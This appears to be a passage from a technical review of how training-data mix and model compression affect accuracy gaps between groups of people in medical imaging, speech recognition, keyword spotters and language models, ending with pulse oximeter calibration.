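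Becker and colleagues object to judging data by a model's performance at all. Performance also depends on the type of model and how it was trained, so the data may not be the cause of a poor result. They add that including rare cases and a wider range of patients can lower a model's average score while making it more useful in a clinic. The Bogotá results illustrate the first problem. All five networks learned from the same images, but their specificity on darker skin (the share of benign lesions they recognized as benign) ranged from 0% to 59%. To find out how much of a gap comes from the data, researchers have to keep the network and training procedure the same and change only who is in the training set.

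## Experiments that vary who is in the training data

In an early experiment of this kind, balance between the sexes appeared decisive. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize 14 diseases on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women's images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points and kept the total number of images the same. Each random split of the data had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of cases of each disease among men and women. They repeated the experiment on 20 splits and measured each network's AUC separately for men and women.

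Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the same happened with the sexes reversed. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. The researchers confirmed the general pattern with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a second collection of X-rays.

Increasing one sex's share of the training images from 50% to 100% doubled the number of images from that sex but brought no significant improvement. Larrazabal and colleagues therefore concluded that a balanced dataset was best for both sexes. Their significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because all 20 splits are drawn from the same patients. A significant difference can also be small.

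Training data with equal numbers of men and women can still be unrepresentative if most of the sick patients are men. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment with photoacoustic scans, which use laser light and ultrasound to image tissue. The researchers trained networks on data in which arterial disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. They found that such imbalances can lead a network to use signs of a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Their test pool had only 40 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

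### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the training set. If the set has *n* examples, of which *m* come from the group, then

group's error ≈ *a*/*m*^*p* + *b*/*n*^*q* + *c*.

The term *a*/*m*^*p* stands for what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, such as how people with a certain accent pronounce a vowel, and it shrinks as those examples increase. The term *b*/*n*^*q* stands for what the model can learn from anyone, such as how speech differs from kitchen noise, and it shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The constant *c* does not shrink with more data of the same kind. A microphone that cuts off part of the speech would raise *c*.

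If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model treats it that way, *a* is zero and the group's share makes no difference. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, *b* is zero because each model uses only its own group's data.

Suppose that a keyword spotter has 10,000 training examples and that, for speakers with one accent, *a* is 1, *b* is 2, *c* is 0.02, and both exponents are 0.5. These constants are invented to show how the terms combine.

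| Group's share | Group's examples | Own-data term | Total-data term | Floor | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Raising the group's share from 1% to 10% nearly halves its error rate, while going from 50% to 100% lowers it by only 0.4 points. A curve like this would explain why Larrazabal and colleagues saw a loss at 25% but no clear gain beyond 50%.

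The formula also shows whose data to collect. When the group's share is 1%, another 100 recordings from the group would lower its error rate from 14.0% to 11.1%, while another 10,000 from everyone else would lower it only to 13.4%.

With no examples from the group, *m* is zero and the formula gives an infinite error. Rolf and colleagues apply it only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples in their fits, so the formula cannot estimate the error for a group missing from the training data.

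They fitted the formula to five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions grouped by patient age, book reviews grouped by genre, online course records grouped by students' education, and census records grouped by sex. For the animal and vehicle photographs, the number of examples from the group had almost all the influence. In the three datasets without images, the total number of examples had more influence.

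The exponent *p* also varied widely. It was 0.47 for photographs of animals, so halving the own-data term would take a little over four times as many photographs. It was 0.20 for skin lesions of patients aged 55 and over, so halving the term would take 32 times as many images. If that estimate is right, a maker could not remove the own-data part of an age gap by recruiting a modest number of additional older patients.

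### The best mix for everyone

A maker who cares only about the average user might expect to do best by matching each group's share of the training set to its share of use. Rolf and colleagues proved that, under their formula, this is usually wrong. Moving an example into a group lowers that group's error by an amount proportional to *a*/*m*^(*p*+1), and the effect on the average is that amount times the group's share of use. The average is lowest when no further move would help, which happens when each group's share of the data is proportional to

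(share of use × *a*)^(1/(*p*+1)).

The power is less than 1, so it pulls the shares closer together. Suppose the accent group makes up 10% of users, and the constants in the table apply to everyone. The best share for the group is then 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%. Raising the group's share from 10% to this level lowers its error rate from 7.2% to 6.3% and raises everyone else's from 5.05% to 5.11%. The overall rate falls slightly, from 5.26% to 5.23%.

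The proof assumes that *a* and the exponents are the same for all groups. Under that assumption, a group whose share of use is no larger than an equal division among the groups should get at least that share of the training data. If a small group is much easier to learn than the others, its *a* is lower and its best share of the data may be below its share of use. The fitted exponents differed between groups, so the proof does not strictly apply to any of the five datasets. The experiments still support the practical point, because over a wide middle range of mixes the overall error hardly changed while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. Overall error rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin images.

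The researchers also tested whether reweighting could make up for a poor mix. Giving underrepresented groups more weight had little effect on the course and census records and increased the error on book reviews. A method that focuses on whichever group has the highest average loss worked better on the two image datasets. Both approaches helped most when a group's share was very small, and neither matched the benefit of a well-chosen mix. Rolf and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the data influenced performance most consistently. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of weights can fade as a neural network trains, but the models used for the course and census records were random forests, which learn quite differently.

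Rolf and colleagues simulated using a small pilot sample to plan a larger collection. They fitted the formula to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and chose the mix that it predicted would minimize the higher of the two groups' errors. On average over ten trials, these mixes did better than equal shares or population shares. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot sample.

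The formula also fails when training on data from one source makes the model less accurate on data from another. One of the studies that supplied the skin images, SONIC, contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. Removing SONIC raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, even though it shrank the dataset by 44%. The network may have learned to associate the look of SONIC images with benign lesions.

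### Gaps that balance did not close

A group's error rate can fall as its share of the training data increases and still be higher than everyone else's. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, compared results for men and women using the same two X-ray collections as Larrazabal and colleagues. They trained networks on 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so they used only one per patient, choosing one labelled with the disease where possible.

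The share of women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain the gaps in performance between men and women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the networks did better on men in the NIH data even when every training image came from a woman. In the CheXpert data, they did better on women regardless of the share of women in training. If an anatomical difference caused the gap, it should have favored the same sex in both collections.

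Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue obscures the lungs on X-rays. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of each image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them remained. They then trained networks on either the NIH or the CheXpert collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps in pneumothorax detection appeared only on NIH test images, even when the networks had trained on CheXpert. This suggests that something in the NIH test data, rather than the training mix, produced most of the gap.

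Wrong labels are one possible explanation. A program assigned the labels from radiologists' reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs that it had recorded many sick patients as having "no finding", especially in the NIH data. Chest drains are another possible explanation. In both collections, according to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. If drains are more common among men with a collapsed lung in one collection and among women in the other, the networks' reliance on them could reverse the gap from one collection to the other. A maker who collected more X-rays of women would not fix either problem.

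Sometimes a network did better on a group when that group was absent from the training data. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained networks to outline the kidneys, liver and pancreas on CT scans. From each of two collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, they drew training sets of equal size containing only men or only women, and others containing only people under 50 or only people over 70. They scored the outlines by Dice, a measure of overlap with an expert's outline that equals 1 for a perfect match.

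In the TotalSegmentator collection, outlines of men's kidneys were about 6% worse after the network trained on women's scans than after it trained on men's. Outlines of women's kidneys showed no such loss when the network had trained only on men's scans. In the AMOS collection, outlines of women's left kidneys were 1.25% better after training on men's scans than after training on women's, a statistically significant difference. In both collections, outlines of the left kidneys of people under 50 were also slightly better when the training scans came only from people over 70.

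The researchers suggest that performance depends on the variety of the images. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volume varied more among men than women, with standard deviations of 80 and 69 milliliters, so a network trained on men may have seen most of the kidney sizes found in women. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They also made 32 comparisons of Dice scores between training groups, of which one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The improvements of 1% or 2% are therefore weaker evidence than the 6% losses for men's kidneys.

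Čevora and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on the other, after matching the patients for age and sex. Dice scores fell by up to 11%. A different hospital, scanner or mix of diseases could therefore harm performance at least as much as leaving one sex out of the training data entirely.

### Predicting when a group's share matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases and not in others. They used four datasets: handwritten digits colored red or green, chest X-rays, the HAM10000 skin images, and online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random sample, then continued training it on 11 mixes of two groups. One group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, while the total amount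 of data stayed the same. They divided the same data into groups in several ways, for example by age, sex or type of image.

To summarize each result, they fitted a straight line to a group's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) as the group's share of the training data increased. The slope is the estimated gain in accuracy when the training data goes from having no examples of the group to having only examples of the group. Slopes in the three real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The table gives some of them, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

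| Division of the data | Gain when all weights could change (points) | Gain when only the last layer could change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images: source of the data | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Skin images: sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images: age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Chest X-rays: front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays: age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays: sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
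| Skin images: random halves | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The X-ray model was almost as accurate on older patients when the later round of training included none of them as when it included only them. But the skin model was far less accurate on images from a source left out of that round. The slope for random halves should be zero, so the value of −1.0 gives a rough idea of how noisy the figures for skin images are.

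The result for sex differs from that of Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that sex balance clearly mattered for chest X-rays, but the two experiments started from different models. Larrazabal and colleagues used networks previously trained only on everyday photographs. Alloula and colleagues' model had already trained on 33,237 chest X-rays, about half of them from women, before it was trained on a mix with "0%" women. The two experiments also used different X-ray collections, and Alloula and colleagues looked at only one condition, fluid around the lungs. When they trained models from scratch on the different mixes, a group's loss changed with its share about ten times as steeply as when only the last layer could change. A flat slope in this experiment is therefore not evidence that a device maker can leave a group out altogether.

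A straight line also understates how steeply the loss changes near zero. On average, the slope was about twice as steep between 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, as over the whole range. As in Rolf and colleagues' formula, a group's first examples tend to help the most.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained model represents the two groups differently. The last layer of a neural network makes its prediction from a list of numbers that the previous layer produces. If the lists for sick men and sick women are similar, and so are the lists for healthy men and healthy women, a last layer trained on men should work for women too. Otherwise, it needs examples from both. The researchers call the size of the difference between the two groups' lists latent separation.

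In the simple case of colored digits, the model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. Color is irrelevant to that task, and the model represented red and green digits almost alike. It had to learn the digits' shapes, so its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Removing one color from the later training hardly changed accuracy on that color, but removing the low or the high digits sharply reduced accuracy on those digits.

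They also proved a theorem. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two groups' lists among cases with the same correct answer, taking the larger value for positive and negative cases. Now train two last layers on different mixes of the groups, without changing the earlier layers. Then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

For cases with the same correct answer, one group's lists differ from everyone's by at most ε, so each last layer's accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the two last layers on the group is therefore within 2ε of their overall difference.

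The theorem supports only half of the hypothesis, because it guarantees a small effect when the separation is small but not a large effect when the separation is large. The limit is also loose. With ε at 0.05, it allows a group's accuracy to change by 10 points even if overall accuracy stays the same, whereas the largest average slope with only the last layer trained was 2 points. For every division of the skin images, including random halves, the limit exceeded 50 points and so was of no practical use. The researchers attribute this to the small test set of 1,000 images.

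The way the researchers measured separation is another weakness. The theorem refers to the complete list, which had 1,024 numbers in the X-ray model, but they compared the groups one number at a time and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number taken separately and still differ in how the numbers combine. The average can therefore be smaller than the ε the theorem requires, so a limit calculated from it is not guaranteed.

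The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes mainly from the experiments. In all three real datasets, divisions with greater separation tended to have steeper slopes. When all weights could change or training began from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each correlation was calculated from only five to ten divisions of a dataset, so some are very imprecise.

In the online comments, a group's sensitivity to its share of the training data also correlated strongly with two other possible explanations, the pretrained model's accuracy on that group (0.93) and the imbalance between toxic and harmless comments (−0.95). The comments alone could not show which explanation is right. Neither of these two worked for the skin images, while separation correlated with sensitivity in every dataset.

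To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained an X-ray model with a penalty for representing groups differently. Separation, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average effect of a group's share fell from 1 percentage point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. A less accurate model may benefit less from any particular group's data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separation. The theorem cannot explain the result either, because at a separation of 0.87 it is consistent with any change in accuracy.

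### Whether a developer can use it

The most useful test involved two large pretrained radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Alloula and colleagues measured how far apart different groups of X-rays were in each model before any further training. X-rays taken from different angles or with different equipment were further apart than those of men and women or of different ethnic groups. The researchers correctly predicted that balancing the training data by angle or equipment would help more than balancing it by sex or race. Balancing by angle or equipment raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race changed little.

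A developer who starts from a pretrained model could use the same measurement to rank the attributes in its records and decide which to balance first. The developer would need to include randomly formed groups in the comparison, since small samples can make any two groups look different. The ranking does not reliably show by how many points balancing an attribute would change accuracy, and the researchers decline to recommend particular proportions.

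Separation also does not predict which groups have high error rates. It relates to how much the accuracy for a group depends on that group's share of the data, and accuracy can be low at any share. In the chest X-rays, the networks did poorly on some groups that gained almost nothing from additional examples. To improve accuracy for those groups, a developer would have to look at the labels, the sensor or the task itself. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies could misuse a finding that a group's share has little effect to avoid paying for data from marginalized groups.

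Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the decision threshold. Fluid around the lungs was present in 35% of X-rays from portable machines and 11% of those from fixed ones, so changing the share of portable X-rays also changes how common the condition is in the training data. That can shift all of a model's scores up or down. Such a shift does not affect AUC, and the slopes for AUC were often smaller. For the angle of the X-ray, the slope was 1.2 points of AUC, compared with 3.4 points of balanced accuracy. Where a shift in scores is the cause, a maker could correct part of the loss by moving the threshold, without collecting any data.

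### Groups that an experiment cannot vary

Researchers can change a group's share of the training data only if someone recorded who belongs to the group. Larrazabal and colleagues noted in 2020 that most public medical image collections did not give patients' sex. Čevora and colleagues contacted the owners of 13 collections of abdominal CT scans and obtained patient details for three. Two of those were large enough for their experiment. Researchers cannot repeat the 11-mix experiment for skin tone with HAM10000 because it does not record skin tone.

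The recorded groups are often crude. Alloula and colleagues divided patients into white and non-white, and caution that a flat slope for such broad categories does not rule out an effect for a particular ethnic group. The fall in accuracy they found for one source of skin images may also reflect a combination of differences in cameras, patients and diseases. Čevora and colleagues matched their groups as closely as they could on hospital, scanner and type of scan, but consider it nearly impossible to isolate a single trait.

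An artificial gap may also be milder than a real one. When researchers remove women from a hospital's data, the remaining men still went to the same hospital and were X-rayed on the same machines as the women in the test set. People missing from a device's training data may differ from those in it in several ways at once. For example, a frail 85-year-old woman who never joined a study of fall detectors may walk with a frame, wear the watch loosely and fall more gently than the volunteers. Removing women from a group of healthy volunteers cannot show how badly the detector would work for her.

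## Experiments that shrink models to fit on devices

The experiments above varied the training data but kept the network at full size. Devices have limited memory, computing power and battery life, so engineers often shrink the network or give it less detailed input. Either change can harm some users more than others, even if the training data stay the same.

### How engineers shrink a model

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that they no longer affect the output. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Wanda, a newer method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the input it receives and removes the weights with the lowest products. Developers can prune in stages during training, which lets the remaining weights adjust, or all at once afterwards.

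Setting some of a model's weights to zero does not shrink its file unless the software stores the zeros compactly, and it does not reduce computation unless the processor can skip the multiplications by zero. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) zeroed individual weights in language models and found no saving in storage or time on Apple's processors. Removing whole layers, by contrast, makes a network smaller on any hardware.

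Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Converting a network's weights from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory they take to a quarter. If the weights range from −1 to 1, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. Four bits allow only 16 values, and rounding can change a weight by up to 0.067.

Engineers can also choose a smaller architecture, with fewer layers or simpler operations, and train it from scratch. In distillation, they train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

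Reducing the input also saves power. Lowering a microphone's sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 readings a second halves the data but loses the higher frequencies. Poorer audio may affect some people more than others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's voices more than men's.

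### Whether rare cases depend on the lost capacity

Engineers can remove a weight that affects only rare examples while barely changing a model's average accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for this effect in networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photograph. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression and tested whether compression changed each class's accuracy by a different amount from the average.

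| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.5% | 119 |

At the 5% significance level used, about 50 classes would appear in the last column by chance, and the result for 30% pruning is barely above that. Heavier pruning clearly affected classes unequally, more than quantization did. But some of the images whose predictions changed were poor tests. In a study with 85 people, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others.

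Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to groups of people in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, a paper that later studies of compression and fairness build on. The team trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the networks' weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but error rates changed by different amounts for different groups.

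| Error | Full network | 95% of weights removed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other men classified as blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Other women classified as blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |

The 50% increase for men is in errors on men who are not blond, who are common in the data. The researchers emphasize this increase, but they link it to the rarity of blond men. The networks missed most blond men before pruning, and pruning raised the miss rate less for them than for blond women. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age was clearer, as errors rose by 36% for people labeled as not young and by 21% for young people.

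*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that developers may be able to remove up to 90% of a network's weights without adding bias, if they use suitable training and then fine-tune the pruned network. Removing more weights did add bias.

### Keyword spotters in four languages

Hutiri and colleagues tested keyword spotters, which are much closer to a voice-triggered alarm than models that process celebrity photographs are. They used five datasets of between 53,608 and 200,628 recordings each: Google Speech Commands and parts of the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. From the multilingual corpus, they took equal numbers of male and female recordings of each word. For all five datasets, they also balanced the sexes within every batch, the small set of examples that a network processes before each adjustment of its weights.

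The researchers compared two small networks, one lighter than the other, with audio sampled 16,000 or 8,000 times a second. For each combination, they tried 864 ways of converting sound into numbers, for example with longer or shorter frames. This produced 3,456 models for each of five datasets, or 17,280 in all. They then chose 169 models for high accuracy, low bias or both, and pruned each in 72 ways, removing between 20% and 90% of the weights. This produced another 12,168 models.

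To score a model, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Their measure of bias is

reliability bias = sum over groups of |ln(group's score / overall score)|.

Suppose that a model scores 0.80 overall, 0.84 for men and 0.76 for women. These figures are invented. Its reliability bias is

|ln(0.84/0.80)| + |ln(0.76/0.80)| = 0.049 + 0.051 = 0.100.

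When one group scores above the overall score and the other below it, the sum equals the log of the ratio between the two groups' scores, here ln(0.84/0.76). A bias of 0.1 therefore means that the better score is about a tenth higher than the worse one. The measure does not depend on the level of performance. If pruning halved all three scores, the bias would still be 0.100, although the device would fail far more often for everyone.

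Models were less accurate at the lower sampling rate and with the lighter network, and the gap between men and women also tended to be wider. The Kinyarwanda models were an exception, with a narrower gap at the lower sampling rate. They were also much less accurate than the others and always worked better for women, while the German, French and English models trained on the same corpus worked better for men. Hutiri and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset and the language itself may explain the Kinyarwanda models' low accuracy, but they did not test this.

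The dataset affected bias far more than the hardware-driven choices did. The study's analysis of variance implies that the dataset accounts for about 59% of the variation in bias among the trained models, while the type of network and the sampling rate each account for less than 1%. With Google Speech Commands, the input format could reverse the performance gap between women and men. Light models at the lower sampling rate did better on women when they used the energy in each frequency band directly, and better on men when a further calculation condensed those values into 10 to 14 numbers.

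Removing 20% or 50% of the weights barely changed the typical model's accuracy or bias. When more weights were removed, the results depended on how much the training program adjusted the remaining weights during pruning. With 90% removed and the smallest adjustments, the median score fell by more than 0.5 and the median bias rose by 0.18. Larger adjustments prevented much of this damage. Pruning generally widened the gap more in light networks and at the lower sampling rate, though again not for Kinyarwanda. It had less effect on bias in the two English datasets. At every level of pruning, some models became more accurate and some became less biased.

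Balanced training data therefore did not guarantee equal performance. One possible reason is that the researchers balanced recordings, not speakers, so one sex's recordings could have come from fewer people. They also split the multilingual data by pairs of speaker and word, so the same person could appear in training with one word and in the test with another. The scores may therefore overstate how well the model works for new speakers. The experiment compared only male and female speakers and did not test for differences by accent, age or speech disorder, any of which could produce larger gaps.

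Hutiri and colleagues recommend choosing the least biased model among those within 1.5% of the best accuracy score. For the light network at the lower sampling rate, trained on Google Speech Commands, this reduced the bias from 0.041 to 0.0018 and the accuracy score only from 0.778 to 0.775. But 0.0018 is too low to be a reliable estimate of the model's bias. The test set had roughly 5,200 recordings, about 1,500 of them by women. Chance alone would typically produce a bias of about 0.016 in a set of that size, so a search through hundreds of models will find some with almost no measured bias. A device maker would need to test the chosen model on new recordings to learn how much of the improvement is real.

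### Compressed speech recognition

Larger speech models transcribe everything a person says. Researchers usually measure them by word error rate, the number of mistaken, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compressed eight models from OpenAI's Whisper family and its distilled versions. The main test used Fair-Speech, which has 26,471 voice commands read by 593 people who reported their own ethnicity.

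At full size, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 9.8% for Black speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers, the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Removing half the weights with Wanda, a pruning method, raised the error rate by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.4 for Asian speakers. Assuming each error takes five seconds to correct, the gap between the two groups grew from 30 to 64 seconds of correction per minute of speech. With a more thorough search for the best transcript, the gap grew by 86% instead of 111%. Differences in background noise did not explain the ethnic gap, but the researchers could not rule out other differences in recording quality.

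The same pruning of smaller models shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Whisper model, half the weights removed | Change in ratio of highest to lowest group error rate | Change in gap between Black and Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −34% | +24% |
| Small | −2% | +52% |
| Medium | +35% | +88% |
| Large | +58% | +111% |

Pruning the base model harmed the best-served group proportionally more, so the ratio fell, but the gap in errors per minute widened. The ratio fell by 56% for the tiny model. An auditor who looked only at ratios could conclude that pruning had made the smaller models fairer.

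Storing weights in eight bits did almost no harm, with a significant change in only seven of 427 comparisons. Four bits did more damage, especially to the tiny model, which has 39 million weights and is the most likely of these models to fit on a small device. With one 4-bit method, its error rate on another dataset rose by 5 percentage points for Canadian accents and by 13 for African ones. The model also produced more runaway transcripts, which repeat phrases or grow far too long. Among 66 recordings of speakers with a Kanuri accent, from West Africa, the number of runaway transcripts rose from 3 to 20.

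In 21 of 27 comparisons, distilled models had a smaller ratio between the error rates of the worst- and best-served groups than their larger originals did, but distillation raised the error rate for every group.

The largest Whisper model has 1.55 billion weights, which take up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is far too large for a watch, so the keyword spotters are better evidence for such devices. Ginjala and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each model, and only on recordings of people reading aloud.

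### Whether fine-tuning restores accuracy evenly

Developers often train a pruned model further to recover lost accuracy. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) tested this on a speech-language model that connects Whisper's sound-processing layers to a large language model. They removed the top sound-processing layers two at a time and retrained the connection after each cut.

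Removing two of the 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate on Fair-Speech from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. The researchers calculated that this rise is statistically significant, but it could still be noise because they trained each version only once and treated recordings by the same person as independent. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

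The researchers then fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original language model unchanged. The table shows word error rates with four layers removed.

| Speakers | Unpruned | Four layers removed | Four removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 16.3% | 14.2% |
| White | 20.6% | 22.7% | 18.8% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 22.1% | 18.0% |
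| Black | 27.2% | 34.3% | 32.5% |
| All speakers | 21.6% | 25.2% | 22.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered the error rate for every group and brought the overall rate nearly back to its level before pruning. White and Native American speakers ended up with fewer errors than before pruning, but the rate for Black speakers was still more than five points higher than before. A device maker who checked only the overall rate might miss that increase.

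The pattern was weaker on recordings from Mozilla Common Voice. The gap between South Asian and US accents in English grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points after eight layers were removed, but the ratio stayed at about 1.4. For Dutch, the ratios between accents and between the sexes also changed little. The most striking results in this study and in the Whisper study come from the same 593 Fair-Speech speakers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

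### Stereotypes in compressed language models

Some phones and home assistants run language models that answer questions. Researchers often test these models for stereotypes by measuring how often they prefer an answer that fits a social stereotype. These tests do not measure error rates for different groups of users or how well a device understands the person speaking to it.

Average scores can also hide changes caused by compression. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights. On a test about gender and occupations, one 3-bit version of Meta's Llama model chose stereotypical answers about 6 percentage points more often than the uncompressed model in examples about men and 4 points less often in examples about women, so the overall score hardly changed. Removing 15% of the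 layers instead produced a rise of about 7 points for men and a fall of about 9 points for women.

Compressed language models are usually checked by measuring perplexity, or how poorly they predict text. Rath and Maliakkal found that perplexity can miss a large change in stereotyping. They asked models questions such as which of two people did something, but gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". When they used the pruning method Wanda to remove half of Mistral-7B's weights, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotypical answers rose from 28% to 52%. The other two models they tested showed almost no increase in stereotyping at that level of pruning, but both showed an increase when 70% of their weights were removed.

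Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy on factual questions. On one set of questions, the compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure facts than on well-known ones, although they still answered the well-known questions correctly more often. Obscure facts are not groups of people, but the result is a reason to measure the effect of compression instead of assuming that it always harms rare cases most.

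### Testing the version that goes into the device

Compression can change subgroup results in either direction, so a maker cannot rely on results from the full-size model. The final validation has to use the exact compressed model that the maker will install. Tests on full-size models can still help narrow the choice of model. Ginjala and colleagues found that ranking the Whisper models by the ratio between their worst- and best-served groups gave almost the same order before and after compression, even though the gaps changed.

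Testing the full and compressed models on the same recordings makes the loss of accuracy easier to measure. Suppose the full model is right on 270 of 300 recordings from one group and the compressed model on 258, a loss of four percentage points. If only the full model was right on 18 recordings and only the compressed model on six, the standard error of the loss is 1.6 points. With a separate set of 300 recordings for each model, it would be about 2.6 points, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

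If nobody recorded which group each person belongs to, the maker can inspect the examples on which the full-size and shrunken models disagree. In the celebrity photographs, removing 90% of the weights changed the most common prediction for 3,229 test images, and the full-size networks were right on only about half of those. Hooker and colleagues propose having an expert look for patterns in such examples. They compared 30 networks of each kind, which a maker might find expensive.

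The recordings or images also need to come from the device's own sensor. In the ImageNet experiments, Hooker and colleagues found that networks with 90% of their weights removed were about 5% less accurate than full networks on clean photographs, in relative terms, but 40% less accurate on photographs with shot noise, the grain typical of poor light. A compressed model that does well on clean images could therefore fail with a cheap camera. Discarding data from good recordings can imitate a lower sampling rate, but not a particular microphone's noise or the muffling by its casing. For a voice-triggered alarm, the maker would have to record people of different ages and accents through the finished product, at the distances and in the rooms where they will use it.

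## What has been observed in devices already in use

Once a device is on sale, people outside the company can test it too. To find a gap in accuracy between groups, they need the correct answer for each of the device's outputs and some record of who belongs to which group. Hospitals often have both for the pulse oximeter, and studies of how well it works on different people go back more than 30 years.

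### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red light (660 nanometers) and infrared light (940 nanometers) through the finger and measures how much gets through. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, so part of the signal pulses. The device calculates

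*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts *R* into a saturation with a calibration curve. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25*R*, which gives 95% for an *R* of 0.6 and 90% for an *R* of 0.8.

Makers find the curve by having healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record *R* and measure the true saturation in arterial blood samples. The fitted curve has a few constants and is far simpler than a modern learned model, but those constants still come from a sample of people. Makers developed the early devices on groups that were not racially diverse.

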